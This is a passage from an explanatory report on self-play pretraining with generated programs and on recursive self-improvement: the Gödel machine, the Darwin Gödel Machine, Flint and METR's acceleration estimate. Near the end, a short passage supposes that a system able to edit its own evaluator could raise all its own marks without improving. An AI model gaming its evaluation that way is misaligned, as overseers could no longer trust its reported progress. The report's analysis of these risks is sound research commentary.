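| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal mathematics | 3.38 | 7.39 | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Audio (8-bit) | 2.27 | 3.93 | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 | 0.249 | – |
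| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The learner improves steadily on seven kinds of data it has never trained on, which is the best evidence so far for the fifth premise. However, a large exponent only means that the loss approaches its floor quickly. The floor may be high, so a self-play model can have a better exponent for text than a model trained on text and still predict text much worse.

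The difference in loss is large. A loss of 5.34 bits is about as much uncertainty as a choice among 40 equally likely characters, and a model could reach it mostly by noticing which characters recur in a passage. The scaling law in the section on information theory implies a loss of less than one bit per byte for a very large model trained on human text. Such a model is far bigger, which could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

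The DNA score also has a simple explanation. The data use eight symbols, the four bases in upper and lower case, and the case tends to stay the same for long stretches. A predictor that used this pattern and gave each of the four bases equal probability would need only a little over 2 bits per symbol, without any information about genes.

The fitted exponents also seem fragile. The photographs come in two versions that differ only in whether each pixel's three colour values are stored side by side. The exponent is 0.145 for one version and 0.066 for the other, even though Cowsik and colleagues report that the order made no appreciable difference to the predictions.

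### Comparison with fixed training data

Random programs drawn from the full language improved the learner much more slowly than self-play did. A language that can express every pattern is not enough, because most random programs print nothing useful.

A second comparison used random grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings. For example, the rule "replace S with aSb or with ab" produces ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Sentences and code often have this kind of nested structure, and a person had to know that to choose grammars as training material. Learners trained on grammars did better than the self-play learners on text and code, but substantially worse on images, music, audio and speech. A designer's knowledge of what the data will look like can still help more than an automatic search for useful programs.

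The generator also kept improving. The team trained separate small learners from scratch on programs from earlier and later stages of the generator's training. Programs from later stages had higher epiplexity, meaning more learnable structure, and learners trained on them predicted text, audio and images better. Many of the proposers in the previous section had narrowed their problems by their second round, but this generator did not stall in this way within the training budget.

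### Learning a rule from examples

Language models can often infer a task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. A test of this ability, called in-context learning, is more demanding than a measure of average prediction error. For each task, Cowsik's team gave the learner a series of solved examples followed by an unsolved one. The learner had never trained on any of the tasks.

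With enough examples, the learner came close to 100% on three tasks: reversing a string, looking up a value in a list of pairs, and tracking a stack (where the last item added is the first removed). It also learned to pick the largest or smallest of several numbers and to add two numbers. Learners trained on random programs could do almost none of these tasks, and learners trained on grammars did well only at looking up values.

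The researchers tracked how the model's answers to an addition task changed as it saw more examples. Sums wrap round at 256, so 200 + 100 gives 44. With no examples, the model guessed common bytes. After a few, it started copying earlier numbers, gave wrong answers confidently, and then became much less certain. It got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper half as well by eight. Random weights and program output were therefore enough to produce a model that can test and replace its own guesses about a rule, at least for simple arithmetic.

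### How much people still contributed

Neither network was trained on any human text, images or recordings, so both went beyond human-supplied data in the second of the three senses set out at the start. People still made several important choices.

Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which ones gave the lowest loss on a mixture of web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this lets in a little information about natural data, but there is no obvious way to choose the settings from program output alone. They also chose the reward after trying several at small scale. The ten shortcut instructions include patterns common in human-written programs in this kind of language, and early experiments suggested that they make self-play more efficient. The random-program baseline had the same instructions, so the shortcuts don't explain why self-play did better.

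Small model size is the more serious limit. Current language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and nobody has shown that the curves continue at that scale. The team expects that larger versions may need a richer programming language in which the generator can build reusable pieces, which would introduce the difficulties of library learning.

### Universal structure and contingent information

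Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by separating two things that a model learns from ordinary data. Universal structure means patterns that many unrelated sources share, such as repetition, nesting and the tendency of recent items to recur. Contingent information means facts about one particular world or source. In a news report about a football match, a model can use universal structure to predict that a player's name will appear again, but not to predict who won.

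They write the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information it has learned from, and D_u the amount of universal structure. Ordinary training data increase both D_c and D_u. Self-play increases only D_u, so it can reduce the last term but not the third. The model therefore improves steadily towards a higher floor than that of a model trained on real data.

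The team also argues that if self-play improves about as fast as ordinary training does, universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more human text. If so, computation could replace part of the human data, and only the facts would have to come from outside.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiments don't yet test it. The formula gives the observed curve only if self-play generates universal structure at a rate that follows a power law, and the researchers assume this instead of measuring it. Taken literally, the third term would be infinite for a model with no contingent information, so D_c has to stand for some small fixed amount, perhaps what the model learns from the passage it is reading. The comparison of speeds depends on exponents that changed by a factor of two when the colours in a photograph were rearranged.

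### Is the world too big to simulate?

Richard Sutton and David Silver have argued that machines should learn from experience, and Sutton rejects synthetic data as a substitute for it. In August 2026, a month before the self-play paper, he and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, discussed synthetic data on a podcast. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their view that synthetic data are "a big mistake". They base this view on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world is therefore always approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it from new experience.

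*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one of Javed and Sutton's reasons why faster computers won't weaken this argument. More computing power also lets an agent observe the world in finer detail, so the amount it has to model grows along with its ability to model it.

The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data …* reports that Sutton said synthetic data can't stand in for other people's minds. He also objected that somebody has to decide which data to generate, which brings human judgement back into a process that was supposed to do without it.

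The big world hypothesis is a strong objection to training a model in a simulated world and expecting it to work in the real one. It is a weaker objection to self-play on programs, which doesn't try to simulate the world. A model that has learned to notice repetition can still use that skill when football results and customers' habits change. Cowsik and colleagues agree with Sutton and Javed that facts have to come from interaction with the world.

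Sutton's objection about human judgement applies only in part. The generator selects which programs to write, and the programs change as the learner improves, so nobody has to pick the data. But people designed the generator's reward, and on text the loss was 5.34 with one choice of reward and above 10 with another.

A much more optimistic position draws on the platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, which suggests that models trained on different data are converging on the same underlying picture of reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* argues that if the hypothesis holds, generated training worlds would probably converge on the process that generates reality, and an agent trained in them would be able to act in the real world straight away. The self-play results offer little support for this. The learner picked up generic patterns and improved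 steadily, but its training gave it no way to identify which of the countless worlds containing those patterns is ours.

### A head start on real data

Training on generated programs could still be useful preparation for real data. A model that can already copy, count and track nested structure might learn more quickly. Cowsik and colleagues tested this by training a 24-million-parameter model on real data, starting from either random weights or the weights from self-play.

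| Real training data | Size of the collection (million tokens) | Training until improvement stopped, from random weights | The same, after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds | 152 | 496 million tokens | 320 million |
| Small photographs | 146 | 588 million tokens | 421 million |

After self-play, the model needed about 35% less training on sounds and 28% less on photographs. It also stayed ahead throughout training on web text. But by the end, the gap in loss between the two versions had narrowed considerably on all three kinds of data. Bloem found much the same when he trained his model further on Wikipedia and on the code of the Linux operating system. His model ended at a similar level to one that started from random weights, but reached it about a million training sequences sooner.

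Neither comparison counts the tokens used in self-play. Self-play used up to 34 billion tokens and saved about 170 million on each of these two tasks, so a developer would have to reuse the same weights about 200 times to break even on tokens alone. That could happen, since developers already adapt one pretrained model to many purposes, and the experiment used a single set of self-play weights for all three kinds of data.

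Preparation shortened training but did not reduce the amount of human data used. Both versions of the model trained on the same collection of recordings, the prepared one for about two passes and the other for about three. Neither study tested whether preparation would let a model reach the same loss with a smaller collection, which would reduce the need for human data.

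## Systems that rewrite their own code

Self-play pretraining let a network choose its own training programs, but the system could not change the reward or the training code, which people wrote. A system that could edit its own code might find a better way of working, use it to find one that is better still, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Whether it can continue indefinitely depends partly on how the system decides that a change is an improvement.

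### Proving that a change will help

The strictest rule is to make no change without a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that follows this rule. Its initial software contains a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, the rewards, the cost of each computing step and whatever the designer knows about the environment. It looks for a rewrite of the software together with a proof that

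u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching)

The utility u is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose a machine has a million computing steps left and earns one point per task. At 100 steps per task, it will earn 10,000 points. A rewrite that takes 2,000 steps and cuts each task to 50 steps would leave time for 998,000 / 50 = 19,960 tasks. If the axioms guarantee that similar tasks will keep coming, the machine can easily prove that the rewrite beats keeping the current code. It must also prove that rewriting now beats searching further, which might turn up a better rewrite. Schmidhuber can therefore show that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine accepts is the best available choice and not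 just an improvement on the current code.

The rule excludes some good changes. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a machine with unlimited computing power might still have to skip a helpful rewrite. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because people can't do much about unprovable improvements either.

Time is a more practical obstacle. The initial proof searcher uses a version of Levin search to try programs that write proofs, so it is far too slow to find any but the shortest proofs.

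Proofs about a modern AI agent would also need axioms that nobody has. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. A tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another, even though it seems bound to help. A proof that it helps would have to connect billions of weights to results on tasks the agent hasn't seen. Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof involves doubling a subroutine's speed without changing its results, whereas most useful changes to an agent alter what it does.

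### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof and tests each change on coding tasks. It begins with one coding agent, made of a fixed language model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test attempts and propose a new feature.
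3. Have the parent add the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
4. Test the new agent on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. Store it in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few children. A simple version of this rule would divide an agent's score by its number of children plus one. An agent that scores 40% and has four children would then get a weight of 8, and an agent that scores 30% and has no children would get 30.

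One of the changes the system found was a better editing tool. In simplified form, the old and new versions look like this:

```python
def edit_old(path, whole_file):
    open(path, "w").write(whole_file)

def edit_new(path, old, new):
    text = open(path).read()
    if text.count(old) != 1:
        raise ValueError("passage must appear exactly once")
    open(path, "w").write(text.replace(old, new))
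```

To change one line of a 2,000-line file with `edit_old`, the model has to write out all 2,000 lines. With `edit_new`, it writes only the old line and its replacement. The system also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, which raises the score partly by using more computation on each task.

After 80 rounds with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. This roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but was below the best closed ones. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The Polyglot agent far outscored Aider, a coding tool whose developers had tested it on that benchmark for over a year.

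Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent wrote every edit, so better agents never modified code. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both on both benchmarks. Its archive clearly mattered in the SWE-bench run, where two of the winning agent's ancestors scored lower than the agents they were modified from.

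The version with a fixed editor matters more here because it tests whether better agents make better edits, and apparently they do. However, the original agent had to rewrite whole files, so the gains may instead come from replacing a clumsy tool, which helps only once.

### How far to trust the scores

The Polyglot figures come from only 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller. Choosing the best agent by noisy scores would produce such a drop. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 40%, the best of them would typically score about 56% on 50 tasks by luck alone. This problem affects the SWE-bench score less because the strongest agents attempted 200 tasks.

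That benchmark has other problems. Zhang and colleagues chose the Verified version because people had screened its tasks and judged them all solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 tasks, which models had often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks (82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score of 50% is therefore hard to interpret as a level of ability. The comparison with 20% is more reliable because both agents used the same model and faced the same tests.

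Better evidence comes from moving the finished agents to models and benchmarks that played no part in the search:

| Where the agent evolved | Where it was tested | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

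All four scores went up, so the system's improvements weren't specific to one model or one set of questions. But the same scaffold added 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 10 with o3-mini, which fits the point that a tool's usefulness depends on the model using it.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred significant model fees. They say the system needs this much computing because current models reason less well than the experts who design scaffolds by hand. They call it "an open question" whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run.

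### Choosing ancestors and editing the editor

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, covers several later systems that changed parts of the search the Darwin Gödel Machine left unchanged. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. If agent A scores 45% and its children 40% and 42%, while agent B scores 35% but has descendants at 48% and 52%, B ranks higher because its descendants perform better than A's.

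The survey presents this measure, which it calls clade-level metaproductivity, as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. In Schmidhuber's design, a proof that a rewrite helps also accounts for every later rewrite it affects. Looking at an agent's descendants is a way to estimate these long-term effects empirically. The measure also corrects the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that an agent which scores well on coding tasks will be good at improving itself.

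Live-SWE-Agent (2025) changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while it repairs software. This is runtime program synthesis applied to the agent itself. Gödel Agent (2025) replaces its own functions in memory as it runs.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents couldn't edit them. Hyperagents, from 2026, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as "fully open-ended systems" with better performance in several domains. An editable procedure removes one fixed part of the design, but the description is generous because gains in several domains don't show that improvement will continue.

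### Scaffold, weights and training process

Editing a scaffold, like adding to a library, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their system. They suggest letting the system rewrite its own training script, which they didn't try because training large models takes so much computing power.

Training on self-written programs changes a model's weights, but not the human-written loop that samples, checks and trains. A system that could also change the training process might choose different data, another network design or a new learning rule, and so affect every model trained afterwards. AlphaEvolve did this to a small extent when it cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

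In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also consider the evaluator, the procedure that decides what counts as better. They call a system "open-ended" only if it changes the criteria or machinery of improvement as well as itself, with no fixed outside standard. They describe improvement against a fixed evaluator as bounded. The Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded by this definition because every agent it produces has to do well on the same benchmark.

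The survey covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds that nearly all of them study bounded improvement, usually with an automatic score and a person who audits the outcome. It also finds that the strongest demonstrated improvements rely on the strongest checks. Formal verifiers are the strongest kind of check, and a model's evaluation of its own work is the weakest. Chen and colleagues sorted the papers mainly by automatic rules, and one person corrected the results, so the proportions are approximate. They also point out that work inside leading AI companies is visible only as far as the companies publish it.

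A system that can change its own evaluator can also more easily raise its score without improving. In the extreme case, an agent could raise all its own marks. Keeping the evaluator fixed prevents that, but the system then stops improving once it has nothing left to gain on that measure.

### Flint, a model built with automated research

Jeff Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, co-founded Recursive, which aims to build AI that improves itself. In October 2026 the company released Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. Flint has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion for each token. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that "our small team of people and agents" built it from scratch in under four months, with help on nearly every part from an automated research system called the Eureka Machine.

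The Eureka Machine proposes ideas, writes the code to try them, runs the experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next. Recursive describes its work at three stages:

- Design. Starting from a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, the system tested other arrangements and settled on Flint's.
- Compression. It found a way to store the weights in fewer bits, including those of the output layer, which developers usually leave at higher precision. The compressed model then trained on its own answers, with the uncompressed one as teacher. This took nearly half as many training steps as the company's baseline method and ended within 0.7 points of the uncompressed model.
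- Speed. It wrote specialised code for Apple and NVIDIA chips. Recursive says that Flint runs up to twice as fast as comparable models.

The company reported all of these figures itself, along with the benchmark scores that Infobae lists from Flint's model card. Those scores include 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 54.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. The closest thing to an outside test is an informal trial by WIRED, which Infobae also describes. Over several days, Flint ran smoothly on a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory and handled requests for a to-do list, a web scraper and a simple website. Many models can do that, so the trial confirms that Flint works but not that it outperforms its rivals.

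Accounts of who built Flint differ slightly. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, told WIRED that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the process. The company's post says the system "helped develop" nearly every part. Menow's *Flint, une IA de programmation conçue avec l'aide d'autres agents* notes that a human team remained involved in the project, so it would be wrong to say that an AI created Flint alone.

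Flint is still a more ambitious case than the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its automated research extended to designing and training a new model. Measuring how much the automated research contributed would require knowing how long the same team would have taken without it. The halved training steps provide such a comparison, but for only one component.

Flint also doesn't yet complete the loop of self-improvement, which would require Flint or a successor to make the Eureka Machine better at research. Recursive says this is its goal and calls Flint the starting point, but warns users that Flint may need more guidance than larger closed models. A follow-up, Flint 1.1, completed 93.5% of tasks in the coding program Claude Code, up from 67%, according to company figures in IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud*. The new training focused on formatting tool commands correctly, which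 makes the model more useful but isn't a sign that the research is speeding up.

### Whether improvements compound

A system that helps to build its successor will not necessarily lead to endless improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a feedback loop from self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever today's output helps to produce tomorrow's, which is true of most technologies. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training. They derive the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

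A much simpler model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to an ability score with no upper limit, and each later round adds r times as many points as the one before.

| r | Total gain after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | Never exceeds 20 |
| 1 | 100 | Grows at a steady pace |
| 1.1 | 159 | Grows faster and faster |

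Each row can describe a real feedback loop, but only the loop in the last row accelerates. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results don't show which row it belongs to, because a rise from 20% to 50% could happen whether or not the later improvements came faster than the earlier ones.

AI companies use their own models to develop AI on a much larger scale. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. According to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development, the share was under 1% in February, and the company used its own models to make the ratings.

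A share of tasks isn't a measure of speed. Suppose AI makes half of all research work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast. The slow half now takes up over 90% of the time, so making AI faster still at what it already does would help very little.

An outside estimate of the overall speed came out on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic gave METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, access to internal data and staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval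 of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and found that growth in computing power didn't explain it. If the 80% applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone accounts for a pace of about 1.7 times the old one. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast, the calculation above would give an overall speedup of about 1.9 times.

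This is the best evidence so far of a strong feedback loop in AI development, but METR itself pointed out weaknesses, Diario Popular reports. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details could help others go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

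Even if the estimate is right, the speedup doesn't meet the definition of self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants and the company's computing power was still growing. According to McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could speed up further by default. Outside researchers disagree about how close AI is to making such contributions. In CityNews, the computer scientist John Thickstun says that models have helped write the code for their successors for years, and that attempts to have AI train new systems have brought minor improvements but no creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps.

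### Reading a levelling curve

The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed editor levelled off early, while the full system kept improving with the same model and tasks, so the plateau was a limit of that version's design. A plateau may also be due to the model used. The best SWE-bench agent scored 50.0% with the model it evolved on and 59.5% with a newer one, with no further change to its code.

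Percentage scores can exaggerate a slowdown in an agent's improvement. An agent that halves its failures in each round will go from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5%, so its gains shrink from 25 points to 12.5. Faulty tests can also limit the score. If they reject correct answers on 16% of the tasks, the score will stall at about 84% even if the agent can solve every task.

When a system's score levels off, further rounds of the same search, with the same model and tests, are adding little to it. If the system starts improving again only after people supply a new model or a harder benchmark, that is a serious failure for a system that is supposed to improve itself without help.

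A rising curve is also hard to interpret. In the simple model above, the total gain after five rounds is 45 points for r = 0.95 and 50 for r = 1. A few points of noise in the scores would hide this difference, even though the total gain can never exceed 200 points for r = 0.95 and has no limit for r = 1.
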